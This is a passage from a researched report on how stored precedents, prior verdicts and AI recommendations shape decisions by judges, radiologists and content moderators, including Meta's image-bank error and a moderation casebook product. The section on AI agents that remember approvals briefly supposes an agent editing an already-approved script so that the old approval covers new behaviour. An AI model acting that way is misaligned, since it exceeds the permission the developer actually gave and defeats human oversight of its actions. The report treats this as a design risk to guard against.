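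The second experiment also asked reviewers to explain their decisions. One had given a proposal 5 out of 9, saw invented scores of 1 to 3, and lowered the score to 3. The explanation criticised the applicants for failing to explain something about gut bacteria. That criticism may have been fair, but the reviewer had given the proposal a 5 before seeing the low scores. An auditor who read only the final score and the explanation would not have known that the invented scores had played a part. The judges' written reasons in the war crimes experiment had the same weakness.

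Requiring the AI to cite evidence may work better, because the reviewer can check that evidence. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, describes a tool built at Stanford for a California court that handles debt cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. Staff have a few minutes to check about a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. The tool finds the pages relevant to each requirement, extracts quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file. It then writes a recommendation with links to the evidence.

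The researchers tested the tool with 66 law students, half with access to it and half without, who had up to ten minutes per case. They compared the students' answers with the majority view of three people who had examined each case separately. Students with the tool were 4.9 percentage points more accurate on average and took about a quarter less time. The gains varied by requirement:

| Percentage of answers correct | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
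|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78 | 86 | 88 |
| Balance of the debt | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| Debtor's address | 86 | 89 | 91 |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90 | 93 | 90 |

On two of these requirements, students with the tool did better than students alone or the tool alone, so they can't have been copying every recommendation. The tool made its own mistakes at its usual rate, so this is a fairer test of overall benefit than an experiment with many planted errors.

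Some failures don't show in the averages. With the tool, students caught 67 per cent of the defects in debtors' addresses, compared with 75 per cent without it. They caught far more of the requests that were inconsistent with the complaint, 95 per cent instead of 58, but they must also have rejected more valid ones, because their overall accuracy on that requirement didn't change. These figures are rough, because there were only 24 address defects and 19 inconsistent requests.

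No group saw the recommendations without the citations, so the gain might have come from the recommendations alone. The students also used the tool for only one session. Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on it too much over weeks or months, and they plan a year-long study at the court before deploying it permanently.

### What carries over to precedents

The physicians did not notice that the AI had got worse, and reviewers who have found precedents useful for months may likewise not notice when a policy change or poor search matches make those precedents less reliable. Neely suggests that organisations plant known errors among the cases and measure how many their reviewers catch. Organisations could do the same with precedents by occasionally showing a wrong or ill-fitting one and correcting any resulting error before the ruling takes effect.

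Precedents might also direct a reviewer's attention the way marks on a mammogram do. If all the rulings on her screen concern satire, she may look for satire in the new post and miss a threat.

The size of these effects doesn't carry over to precedents, because a reviewer can set a precedent aside on the ground that its case was different, but can't do that with a verdict on the same case. The 32-point fall in sensitivity therefore doesn't predict the effect of a bad precedent. Blind review carries over only in part. An organisation can hide the AI's verdict from every reviewer, but hiding the precedents from everyone would leave it with no precedent system. It can still hide them from a few reviewers, an approach the cascade models support.

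In a sample of 100 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds that Worledge and colleagues at Stanford checked, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. The researchers therefore had people label the cases afresh instead of treating the court's decisions as correct. A tool that retrieved those decisions as precedents would have shown staff only approvals.

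Reviewers who see a verdict and precedents together may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a platform trains its AI on the removals its moderators made in March. When a similar post arrives in June, the AI recommends removal, and the search tool returns five of those March removals as precedents. The reviewer seems to have six reasons to remove the post, but the AI's verdict adds little to the five rulings it learned from. The radiologists who ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own made a similar mistake, but a reviewer would find this one harder to spot unless the screen showed what the AI had learned from.

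## Records from courts, sentencing databases and hospitals

In most of the experiments so far, the decisions affected nobody. Courts and hospitals have used earlier rulings and reports for decades in decisions with real consequences, and their records show what happens over years of ordinary work. But researchers seldom control who sees which ruling or report, so they can't rule out other explanations unless something in the records works like random assignment.

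### District courts and the appeals courts above them

A US district court, where federal trials take place, must follow the rulings of the appeals court for its region. Frequent agreement between the two doesn't show that the district court is following those rulings, because both might have reached the same answer independently. Chen and Frankenreiter (2022), in *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, got round this problem by using the random assignment of appeals judges to cases. Some judges are more likely than others to favour, say, employers, so the assignment affects how the appeals court rules but is unrelated to the merits of a similar case waiting in a district court. If the district judge tends to rule in the direction that the assignment pushed the appeals court, the appeals ruling is probably the reason.

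Chen and Frankenreiter looked at cases that were already under way when the appeals court ruled, so the ruling couldn't have prompted the lawsuits. District courts were 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule the way the appeals court had. The effect appeared when both cases belonged to the same area of law and the appeals court had decided the merits. The research began as a 2016 working paper with Susan Yeh, and the journal version, *Judicial compliance in district courts* (Chen, 2023), gives the same estimates. One weakness is that the parties could still settle after hearing about the appeals ruling, which would change the mix of cases left for the judge.

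The effect is several times larger than the 8 points by which the Henan ruling moved Chinese judges, and the judges in the war crimes experiments hardly responded to precedents at all. Those judges could ignore a precedent without consequences, but a district judge must obey the appeals court, and the losing side can appeal if she doesn't. The lawyer whose case is helped by a new ruling will also want to point it out to her.

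Fear of being overturned is the most obvious of these reasons, since a reversal can hurt a judge's reputation and replace her ruling with one she dislikes. Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, tested it one level up, on 450 appeals court rulings from 1961 to 1990 about whether a police search was lawful. They used a statistical model to predict how the Supreme Court would have ruled on each search, and the appeals courts matched the prediction 79 per cent of the time. They then estimated how likely the Supreme Court would have been to review each case if the appeals court had gone against it. If fear were the main reason for compliance, judges should have matched the prediction most often when review was likely:

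| Estimated chance of review | Cases | Appeals court ruled as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 52 | 96% |
| 10–30% | 301 | 79% |
| 30–50% | 21 | 71% |
| 50–80% | 67 | 69% |
| Over 80% | 9 | 56% |

Appeals courts agreed with the Supreme Court less often when it was more likely to review their decisions. Cases likely to reach the Supreme Court often raise unsettled questions, which makes its view harder to guess, but the pattern didn't reverse when Klein and Hume controlled for how predictable the Court was and for the judges' politics. With those controls, a rise in the chance of review from 10 to 50 per cent went with a fall of about 6 points in agreement, just short of statistical significance. The appeals courts' caseload also grew sevenfold over the period, which made review of any one case much less likely, yet agreement hardly changed. The only sign that judges feared reversal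 was that courts the Supreme Court had recently reversed more often were slightly more likely to rule as it would have.

District judges have more reason to worry about reversal, because a party who loses in a district court can usually appeal, while the Supreme Court chooses its cases and takes very few. But Chen and Frankenreiter found that reversals by the appeals court had no significant effect, and they conclude that judges are partly motivated by a duty to follow the law. Klein and Hume suggest that judges want to reach legally sound decisions, and that busy judges save time by asking how courts normally decide such cases. A platform could probably rely on its own reviewers wanting to save time, but it couldn't assume that a contractor with a few weeks' training has a judge's sense of duty.

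None of this shows that following the appeals court made district rulings more accurate, because the appeals court could have ruled the other way if different judges had been drawn, and the district courts could have followed that ruling instead.

### Databases that judges may consult

Judges have more freedom in sentencing, because the law often sets only a maximum penalty or a wide range. In New South Wales, the Judicial Commission runs an online system that includes statistics on other judges' sentences. The Commission's *Research and sentencing* describes the aim as a uniform approach in which judges treat like cases alike but keep their independence.

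Preston (2009), in *A judge's perspective on using sentencing databases*, explains how the sentencing database for environmental crime works. A judge sentencing a company for polluting a river, for example, can search past cases by features such as the harm to the environment, the offender's state of mind and whether there was a guilty plea. The system displays the penalties as a graph, and she can read the earlier judges' reasons to check whether their cases resemble hers. The list of features also reminds her what to consider. Preston, the chief judge of the state's environmental court, argues that the database makes sentencing more consistent, but he doesn't measure the effect. The database had been running for only ten months at the time.

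Preston also points out that past sentences show the range judges have used, which isn't necessarily the range they should have used. The state's Court of Criminal Appeal has consulted the statistics and disapproved of whole patterns of sentencing. This is an important use of a case base, because an appeal judge who saw one lenient sentence at a time might never notice that all of them were lenient. A platform's senior panel could check its own rulings for similar patterns.

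The statistics have to be rebuilt whenever the available penalties change. LSJ's *New sentencing statistics now available on the Judicial Information Research System* explains that on 24 September 2018 New South Wales replaced good behaviour bonds, community service orders and one form of suspended sentence with new orders. Almost a year later, the NSW Bar Association's *JIRS statistics announcement* (2019) announced to barristers that figures for the new penalties were available. Some delay is unavoidable because judges must first pass a fair number of sentences under the new system.

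Scotland built a more detailed system but then failed to maintain it. According to *Assessing Methodological Approaches to Sentencing Data Analysis* (Gormley, 2022), senior judges started the project in 1993 with researchers at the University of Strathclyde, partly to avoid the sentencing guidelines that ministers were proposing. The system eventually held about 15,000 High Court cases, including the results of appeals. The judges decided what made two cases similar. Official records usually identified one main offence, so the researchers let users search by a whole course of conduct when an offender had committed several related crimes.

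Judges were supposed to have a sentence in mind before checking it against the usual range for similar cases, so the safeguard of judging first was part of the system's purpose. They were also free not to check at all. The project had no permanent institution behind it, and when a new head of the appeal court didn't support it, the court service stopped maintaining it. Clerks no longer entered new cases, so the information went out of date and judges consulted it less. Gormley concludes that voluntary use was both the system's main attraction and its main weakness.

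This history explains why the system failed, but not whether it narrowed the gap between strict and lenient judges while they were using it. Comparing judges who used it with those who didn't wouldn't settle this, because the users may have been the judges who already cared about sentencing like their colleagues. An organisation could avoid this problem by giving a randomly chosen half of its reviewers access to earlier rulings before the rest.

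### China's duty to search

In July 2020, China's Supreme People's Court issued rules that require judges to search for similar cases in some circumstances, for example when the law gives no clear answer or when a case is going to their court's adjudication committee, a group of senior judges. The rules define similarity by the basic facts, the disputed issues and the law that applies.

The judge searches in a fixed order: the "guiding cases" selected by the Supreme People's Court, then that court's other decisions, then those of the province's high court, and finally those of her own court and the court directly above it. Except among guiding cases, she should give priority to cases from the last three years. Once she finds a similar case at one level, she may stop. She then reports the search to her colleagues or in a separate document that goes into the case file.

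A guiding case is close to a binding precedent, because the judge should follow it unless it conflicts with newer law or a newer guiding case has replaced it. Other similar cases are advisory. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why, but the court can respond less formally to other cases. These rules would suit a review team with a senior panel, although the permission to stop searching early is risky. A reviewer who stops after finding one old ruling by the panel could miss ten recent rulings that distinguish it.

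The duty makes use easier to enforce than in Scotland. But a search report in the file doesn't prove that the search affected the judgment, any more than the judges' written reasons did in the war crimes experiment. The effect on disparity is also hard to establish, because the rules took effect nationwide on the same day, leaving no courts without them for comparison, and some courts had already begun searching for similar cases. The rules also apply mainly to difficult cases, where judges would disagree more than usual even if the searches helped.

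### Findings of fact that bind later appeals

Precedents normally settle questions of law and leave each court to find its own facts. Asylum appeals in the United Kingdom are an exception. Hundreds of people may claim they would be in danger in the same city, and it would be unfair if one judge found the city safe and another, on the same evidence, found it dangerous. The Upper Tribunal therefore uses some cases to examine conditions in a country thoroughly, often with expert witnesses, and publishes its findings as "country guidance". In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that judges in later cases must follow this guidance unless they have very strong grounds, supported by convincing evidence, not to.

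Critics object that a country can change faster than the tribunal can replace its guidance. In 2020 the tribunal found that it would generally be reasonable to expect a single, healthy Afghan man to move to Kabul, even if he knew nobody there. The Taliban took the city in August 2021. Outdated guidance can also favour applicants. In 2012 the tribunal found that people forcibly returned to Syria would generally risk detention and serious mistreatment by Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in December 2024.

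Events as dramatic as these are easy to prove. A slow deterioration is more dangerous, because the applicant has to collect enough evidence to outweigh a finding that the tribunal based on expert evidence and hundreds of pages of reports. An applicant without a good lawyer may fail even if the guidance is wrong, and each refusal will make the guidance look more settled.

Rulings on AI agents often depend on facts that change as well. A developer might let an agent delete a database table in March because nobody uses it. That ruling would be a poor guide in June if the billing team had started using a similar table. A case base could store the outcome, the fact it depended on, and the date someone last checked that fact.

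### A judge's own recent cases

Judges also remember their own recent cases, whether or not a database shows them earlier rulings. A judge who has just sentenced a murderer might anchor on that sentence and punish the next burglar more severely, or she might see the burglary as mild by contrast and punish it less.

In *Judicial Scarring*, Srinivasan (2023) looked for these effects in 117,915 sentences passed by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois. Some of the judges had just sentenced someone for first-degree murder, which carries 20 to 60 years or life. Srinivasan compared the change in their other sentences with the change in sentences from judges in the same courthouse who had no such case around that time. In the ten days after the murder sentencing, the judges' other sentences were 97 days longer, about 13 per cent of the average sentence.

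The increase fits anchoring rather than contrast, although Srinivasan can't rule out some other psychological explanations. The comparison is valid only if the two groups' sentences would otherwise have moved together. This is plausible, because they were similar before the murder sentencing and the county assigns most cases to judges at random. A murder sentence contains almost no information about what an unrelated burglar deserves, so it's hard to defend the extra time as a reasonable use of evidence.

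The effect was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer, and 211 days larger for those facing the more serious charges. Srinivasan takes this as a sign that a case has more influence when the next defendant brings it to mind. Since 76 per cent of the people convicted of first-degree murder in the county were Black, the extra time fell more heavily on Black defendants. A search tool that finds similar cases could strengthen this influence if it matched them on features that shouldn't matter.

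Asylum judges in the United States showed the opposite tendency. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that a judge who had granted one application was up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject the next. They attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes has to end soon, which may lead a judge who has granted several applications in a row to expect a weak one. As Srinivasan notes, contrast would produce the same pattern, since an ordinary application looks weaker after a strong one, and the two explanations can't be told apart from yes-or-no decisions.

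The results from Chicago and the asylum courts don't contradict each other, because a murder is a rare and extreme case, while the asylum judges were working through a queue of ordinary ones. A moderator's queue is more like the asylum judges'. Contrast may also build up over a long time. Srinivasan cites a study by Leibovitch, who argues that Pennsylvania judges compare the severity of each case with that of their past cases. A moderator who sees only the worst posts might similarly become too lenient with ordinary ones.

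The effects of a reviewer's previous decisions, like the order effects that Troop and Lagnado found, can get into the case base. Nothing there shows that a post stayed up partly because the reviewer had just removed four others. If software shuffles each reviewer's queue, the errors should partly cancel out across many rulings, though any single precedent may still contain one. Storing the order in which each reviewer saw the cases would let an auditor measure the problem.

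### When a report repeats an earlier mistake

Radiologists use the terms "alliterative error" and "satisfaction of report" for repeating a mistake from an earlier report. The earlier report usually concerns the same patient but a different scan, so it falls somewhere between a precedent and a prior verdict. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) defines the error as undue confidence in a patient's previous reports. In one of its cases, a man with throat cancer had repeated neck scans that also showed the tops of his lungs. The reports kept describing the same scarring there, and a radiologist who relied on them didn't examine the area carefully.

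Sources differ in how they name the influence of an earlier diagnosis. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology* calls the uncritical repetition of an earlier diagnosis "diagnostic momentum" and uses "alliterative bias" for the influence of an earlier diagnosis that sounds similar to the correct one. The article also quotes David Larson, a radiologist at Stanford, who cautions that not everything listed as a cognitive bias meets the strict definition.

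Repeated misses are common among the mistakes that hospitals eventually find. *Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014) reviewed delayed diagnoses in radiology. Figures in AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams* imply 656 such cases, and in 196 of them, or 30 per cent, a later examination also missed the diagnosis. Anchoring on the first report could explain the later misses, but so could tumours that are hard to see. A radiologist who had never read the first report might have missed many of the same tumours. To find out how many, a hospital would need someone to read the later scans without the earlier reports.

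Ignoring earlier reports also causes errors. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* lists failure to compare a scan with earlier ones as a separate type of error. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes a man who had regular scans after surgery for colon cancer. A radiologist compared a small spot on his lung only with the previous scan and reported no change. A comparison with all the earlier scans showed that the spot had been growing, and it turned out to be a metastasis. Rulings can drift in the same way. If each reviewer compares a post only with the latest precedent and is slightly stricter, no single ruling will look wrong, but the rule may be very different after twenty rulings.

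### The trainee's draft

In many hospitals a trainee drafts the report on a scan and a consultant, a fully qualified specialist, checks it. Nanapragasam, Bhatnagar and Birchall, in *Trainee radiologist reports as a source of confirmation bias in radiology*, examined 100 consecutive cases from a meeting at which a specialist brain-imaging department reviewed its errors. Trainees had drafted 18 per cent of the department's reports but 52 per cent of the erroneous ones. If those 100 cases were typical of the department's errors, a report that began as a trainee's draft was about five times as likely to be wrong as one a consultant wrote alone:

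> (52 / 18) ÷ (48 / 82) ≈ 4.9

Nanapragasam and colleagues think confirmation bias is probably responsible, meaning that a consultant who has read the draft looks for what it describes and overlooks the rest. An experiment in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* makes this plausible. Trainee doctors tended to accept the researchers' suggested diagnoses, and were just as likely to do so when the preceding suggestions had been wrong as when they had been right.

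But the same figures could arise if trainees made more mistakes and consultants checked their work too quickly. Suppose a department produces 1,000 reports. Consultants write 820 alone and get about 16 of them (2 per cent) wrong. To match the proportions in the study, about 18 of the other 180, which trainees drafted, must still be wrong after checking. If the drafts contained 36 errors, consultants could have missed 18 because they only glanced at the scans, or because the drafts influenced them even though they studied every scan carefully.

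The explanation matters because more checking time would help if the consultants checked too quickly, whereas hiding the draft would help if it misled them. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving consultants the same scans for the same length of time, with and without a trainee's draft. If they made more mistakes with a wrong draft, lack of time couldn't explain the difference. The kinds of error that survive checking would also be a clue. A hurried consultant can easily miss something the trainee left out, because nothing in the draft shows her where to look. Haste is a less likely reason for approving a tumour that isn't there, since the draft shows her exactly what to check.

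Tiredness or thin staffing may also account for part of the difference if trainees drafted many of the reports on scans done outside normal hours, which made up 18 per cent of the department's work and 36 per cent of its errors. Trainees may have drafted reports on harder scans, or colleagues may have been more inclined to bring trainees' mistakes to a meeting that was partly for learning. Yee reports in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* that errors in brain imaging were associated with busier shifts and longer reading times. The longer times are a reason not to assume that haste explains every mistake, though difficult scans probably take longer and cause more errors.

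The study is therefore good reason to distrust a check that starts from somebody else's draft, but only weak evidence that anchoring is the cause. Weak checking is at least as plausible an explanation, because it requires only inexperienced trainees and busy consultants. Both may be true, since a consultant who trusts a draft may also spend less time on the scan, as the mammography readers did when the AI had missed a cancer.

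Nanapragasam and colleagues, quoted by Radiology Business, suggest that making consultants aware of the problem may alone reduce it somewhat without slowing them down. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives reason to doubt this, because attempts to reduce diagnostic errors in other specialties by teaching doctors to correct for their biases have failed. *Let us talk about mistakes* recommends that radiologists interpret the scan themselves before reading anyone else's report. This takes longer than checking a draft, but it would help with both anchoring and inadequate checking, because the consultant would have to read the scan properly.

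The 52 per cent figure includes only the errors that the consultants failed to catch. It doesn't show how many they caught, and a radiologist teaching a Medality course says second readings correct a great many. A hospital could measure both if it kept the trainee's draft, the consultant's final report and the eventual diagnosis.

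## Moderation and AI review systems that reuse past rulings

Some moderation software applies an old ruling to a new post without human review, whereas a consultant who checks a trainee's draft can look at the scan and disagree. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has used such software for years, and one of its mistakes is the clearest documented case of entrenchment.

### The Colombian police cartoon

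In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating someone on the ground, with a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the cartoon 16 months later, after it had been viewed three times. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. The Board's decision, *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), traces the removal to an image bank.

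An image bank stores past rulings in a form that software can apply. When reviewers decide that a picture breaks a rule, Meta can convert it into a hash, a string of data that identifies the picture, and add the hash to a bank for that rule. Software then checks new posts, and sometimes old ones, for the same hash. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, said in a comment to the Board that Meta probably uses a type of hash that still matches if someone rotates the picture or adds a watermark. But the hash contains nothing about the rest of the post, so a photograph of a massacre produces the same match whether a journalist or a supporter of the killers posts it.

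A reviewer had mistakenly put the police cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before a picture enters such a bank. But a second reviewer does little to prevent mistakes if both misread the cartoon for the same reason.

When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal, but under its rule on violence and incitement instead of the one on dangerous organisations. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong. The bank may have influenced the second decision, since Meta can show bank matches to reviewers as guidance, and the Center for Democracy & Technology had warned that a match might make reviewers more likely to remove a post. Meta didn't simply repeat the bank's reason, but one would also expect the rule to change if a reviewer assumed the post was bad and looked for a rule to fit.

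Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of those appeals (98 per cent). Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger further removals.

Meta also had an automatic alert for banked pictures with many successful appeals. The alert reached the engineering team at about the time Meta removed this user's post, but nobody had reviewed the cartoon when the Oversight Board raised the case a month later. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing it. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank, restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts only after the Board raised the case. It barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

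Anchoring explains little of this, because the reviewers rejected the stored ruling in 210 of 215 appeals. If the ruling had been an advisory precedent, they would have made it almost harmless. But the software acted on it before any of them saw a post, and nothing fed their decisions back to the bank, so better training for reviewers wouldn't have helped much.

One case can't show how often such mistakes occur. Meta restored more than 413,000 posts in early 2022 after a bug in its matching technology, which is a different problem from a wrong ruling.

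### What Meta changed

The Board made three recommendations, which Meta was free to reject. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a list that the company updated in June 2026, gives their status:

| Recommendation | Meta's response in 2022 | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked pictures with many successful appeals | Accepted in part | Complete |
| Limit the time taken to remove wrongly banked pictures | Accepted in part | In progress |
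| Publish the rate of wrongly banked content for each policy | Refused | No further updates |

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which the company expected more of its banking teams to adopt. The breaker suspends a banked picture for another review after a few successful appeals, if they are a reasonable share of the total. If it tripped when the first five appeals all succeeded, it would suspend a picture with the cartoon's appeal success rate about 89 per cent of the time. It would suspend a correctly banked picture whose posters win 10 per cent of appeals once in 100,000 times. Even a crude rule could therefore have caught the cartoon after five appeals instead of 215.

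Staff can move a harmless picture to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. This bank is also a store of precedents, and putting a harmful picture in it by mistake would protect later copies of that picture.

By the end of 2024, Meta had added a system that detects when a banked picture matches a large number of harmless posts. The system then stops acting on the picture, and staff are expected to review it within 36 hours. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) confirms that the system covers all the banks for dangerous organisations, the policy area in which the cartoon was wrongly banked. The system should catch another error on that scale, but it might never detect a wrongly banked picture that matches only six posts.

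Meta refused to publish error rates partly on the grounds that a later step may correct an earlier error. The cartoon case does not support this argument well, since the later step corrected the error 210 times without fixing its source. In late 2025, however, Meta reported that it had launched a first version of a new measure of enforcement precision, and it promised to share data with the Board.

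"Complete" is also Meta's own description. The Board had asked Meta to disclose what appeal rates trigger a reassessment and to confirm publicly that the mechanism was active for every bank that targets violating content. Meta's original response gave no rates. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) explains that the Board makes its own assessment and requires proof. By the Board's count, Meta had implemented or made progress on 74 per cent of more than 300 recommendations since January 2021.

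### From showing a ruling to applying it

Meta can set a bank to guide reviewers, add a warning screen or delete a post, so the same stored ruling can have very different force. Review systems in general fall on a scale:

| What the software does | Example | Who can stop a bad ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Shows past rulings | The New South Wales sentencing database | The person deciding the case |
| Proposes an outcome | A count of how similar cases ended | The same person, if she resists the proposal |
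| Decides alone | Meta's removal banks | Someone who hears an appeal or audits the store |

The experiments with jurors, judges and moderators mostly concern the first two levels. The third level has no human reviewer who could be anchored, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the stored rulings, how well new cases are matched to them, and how quickly errors are corrected.

One current product works at all three levels. Moderation API, which sells moderation software, describes it in *Casebook*. When a human reviewer allows or rejects a post, the software stores the decision as a case, along with the text, the reviewer's name, the date and any policy labels, such as "spam". Customers can also import past decisions or add cases by hand. The software's own decisions don't become cases, because "only humans set precedent".

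Moderation API's *How the casebook rules* describes two ways the software can decide a new post without a person. It can repeat a past ruling on exactly the same message, or it can follow several very similar cases if enough of them agree. A case counts only if its labels fit the new post. If a user corrects a rejected advert so it no longer looks like spam, the old rejection for spam doesn't apply, and a person reviews the new version. A person also decides when there are too few close cases, the cases conflict, or the post has a new label.

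The reviewer can open a tab that shows the software's recommended ruling and the closest past cases, with each case's outcome and similarity score. The "nine of ten similar posts were removed" screen described at the start also combines a recommendation with precedents.

These descriptions of the design don't establish that it makes good decisions. The dashboard counts how many reviews the software has avoided, and that number could be just as high if the casebook were full of mistakes.

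### How copied rulings could get through

Letting only humans set precedent is a sensible precaution, because it stops the software from counting its own copies of a ruling as further evidence. But under this rule, a reviewer's decision counts the same whether they thought about the post or copied the answer in the tab.

If a wrong rejection starts an information cascade among reviewers who consult the tab, the software then has a group of matching human rulings and starts rejecting similar posts automatically. Reviewers stop seeing those posts, so they have no chance to rule differently.

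If two cases on similar content conflict, the casebook software applies neither until someone resolves the disagreement, a safeguard that Meta's bank lacked. In the cartoon case, a similar rule could have stopped the removals after the first successful appeal, provided the appeal created a new case. But Moderation API gives an example in which 96 per cent agreement among close cases is enough for an automatic decision. If the software counts cases equally, one correct ruling against 24 copies of a mistaken one would still leave agreement at 96 per cent. A mistake would therefore become harder for any one reviewer to correct each time others copied it.

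The software also needs more evidence to allow a post that the customer's policies flagged than to reject one they didn't flag. This is reasonable for scams, where a missed post may cost someone their savings, but for political speech it means wrongful rejections become automatic more easily than wrongful approvals.

### How the Oversight Board uses its own decisions

The Board treats its past rulings more like a court does. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar, which gives them more force than an advisory precedent but less than a binding one. The Board also tries to choose cases that will guide later decisions, and publishes its reasons in a searchable archive. The short summaries at the top of its decisions have no value as precedents, so anyone relying on a ruling has to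 read the reasoning.

In a June 2025 decision on symbols used by hate groups, the Oversight Board upheld the removal of a post showing a woman in a "Defend Europe" T-shirt with an iron cross bearing a swastika. The Board treated the case as different from its earlier one about South Africa's apartheid-era flag because the new post contained several cues more directly connected to glorifying violence. A minority objected to the removal of another post covered by the same decision, which showed a symbol that both neo-Nazis and some pagans use. Published dissents are useful in a case base because they record doubts that the outcome alone would not show.

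The Board's ruling binds Meta on the post in question. If Meta finds identical content "with parallel context", it must consider whether applying the ruling there is technically and operationally feasible. The ruling affects merely similar posts only if Meta changes its rules or practices, which the Board can recommend but not require.

Image banks can help with identical content. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated image of a woman that Meta left up after automatically closing two complaints without review. Once the Board selected the case, Meta removed the post and banked the image so that software would find and remove copies. A bank can spread a correction as quickly as an error. But the software can only detect that the image is the same, so someone still has to judge whether the context is similar, for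 example when a news report reproduces the image to explain the scandal.

### AI agents that remember approvals

An AI agent could also store its user's approvals. If a developer lets it run a clean-up script on Monday, it might run the same script on Tuesday without asking. This would spare her from approving the same request repeatedly, but somebody, possibly the agent itself, could have edited the script overnight. The command would still match exactly but would do something different, much as a hash can match a picture in a completely different post. A safer design would store the script's contents and the purpose of the approval, and ask again if either changed.

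Approval fatigue may also make the approval poor evidence of what the developer wants. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, who thinks this fatigue sets in quickly. Brandwine gives no data, and Hembree points out that Amazon would profit from selling agents that need less human review. But if Brandwine is right, an agent that remembers the fortieth approval of the day may be treating a careless click as standing permission.

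No published study appears to have measured how often remembered approvals lead agents to do something their users would have refused. Good public figures on how often users approve agents' requests in ordinary work also seem to be lacking. A 99 per cent approval rate would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the agent makes sensible requests or that users approve them without reading them.

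### Sending corrections back to the store

Moderation has better figures on reversals. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews disputes between social media users and platforms in the European Union, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time, and it overturned 52 per cent of removals. People are more likely to dispute decisions that look wrong, so platforms' overall error rate must be far lower. Still, each reversal could help a platform find a bad stored ruling, if the platform checks whether one led to the original decision.

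Few users take a decision to the last stage of appeal, though. According to Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board*, users could have taken more than 200,000 of the company's escalated decisions to the Board in August 2024, but appealed only about 220, or roughly one in 900. This isn't the share of all removals that users challenge, because appealing within Meta is a separate and easier step. But it suggests that a system that finds errors in its stored rulings only through the last stage of appeal will miss nearly all of them.

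Who hears the appeal also matters. The Board recommended that Meta stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions. In its January 2026 response, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible. A reviewer who overturns her own ruling has to admit a mistake. If she upholds it, the case base gains a second ruling even though no one else has judged the case.

### Removing rulings that have expired

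The casebook's labels help when the company abolishes a rule, because new posts will no longer get the label that old rejections depended on. They probably won't help when the company keeps a label, such as "hate speech", but changes what it covers. Staff could then find the affected rulings only if each case also recorded the version of the rule, as suggested earlier.

Rulings can also go out of date while the rule stays the same. In the symbols case, the Board noted that a symbol's use can change over time, and asked Meta to audit its list periodically and remove symbols that no longer belong there. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether it could introduce these audits.

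Meta has tried a more systematic approach in its cross-check programme, which gives posts from certain accounts extra review before removal. An account's place in the programme can expire, and for a small portion of accounts, Meta built an automated process that sends them for re-evaluation before that happens. A case base could likewise give precedents expiry dates and send them for review beforehand. The expiry date would force someone to look at an old ruling, and the review would keep good rulings from lapsing only because nobody had checked them.

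### Checking decisions that nobody disputes

Random blind re-review would find errors that users don't appeal. The organisation would give reviewers a random sample of posts that the software had already decided, without showing them the outcome or the precedents. The cascade models and the exam-marking experiment both support the idea, but there seems to be no published evaluation of it in a moderation system that reuses rulings.

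A simple random sample might miss a bad stored case. Suppose software decides 10,000 posts a month and the company rechecks 1 per cent of them. If the software relied on a bad case for 50 of those posts, the sample has only about a 40 per cent chance of including any of them. If the software based all 10,000 decisions on 400 stored cases, the company could instead recheck one post for each case. That would take 400 reviews instead of 100, but every case the software had used would be checked at least once.

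A customer of Moderation API could also test the casebook before relying on it. The company lets customers turn off automatic decisions while the software continues to learn. Reviewers could then decide every post with the tab closed, and the customer could compare their rulings with the software's. Where the rulings differed, a third person could decide without knowing which one came from the software. Without that third decision, the test would measure only how well the software imitates the reviewers.

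### Recording who relied on which case

After overturning the banked ruling on the cartoon, Meta could restore the other posts because it could still identify them. The Board later recommended that Meta preserve content and accounts affected by an open case, since permanent deletion could make a ruling impossible to apply. Meta accepted the recommendation in full and lists the work as complete.

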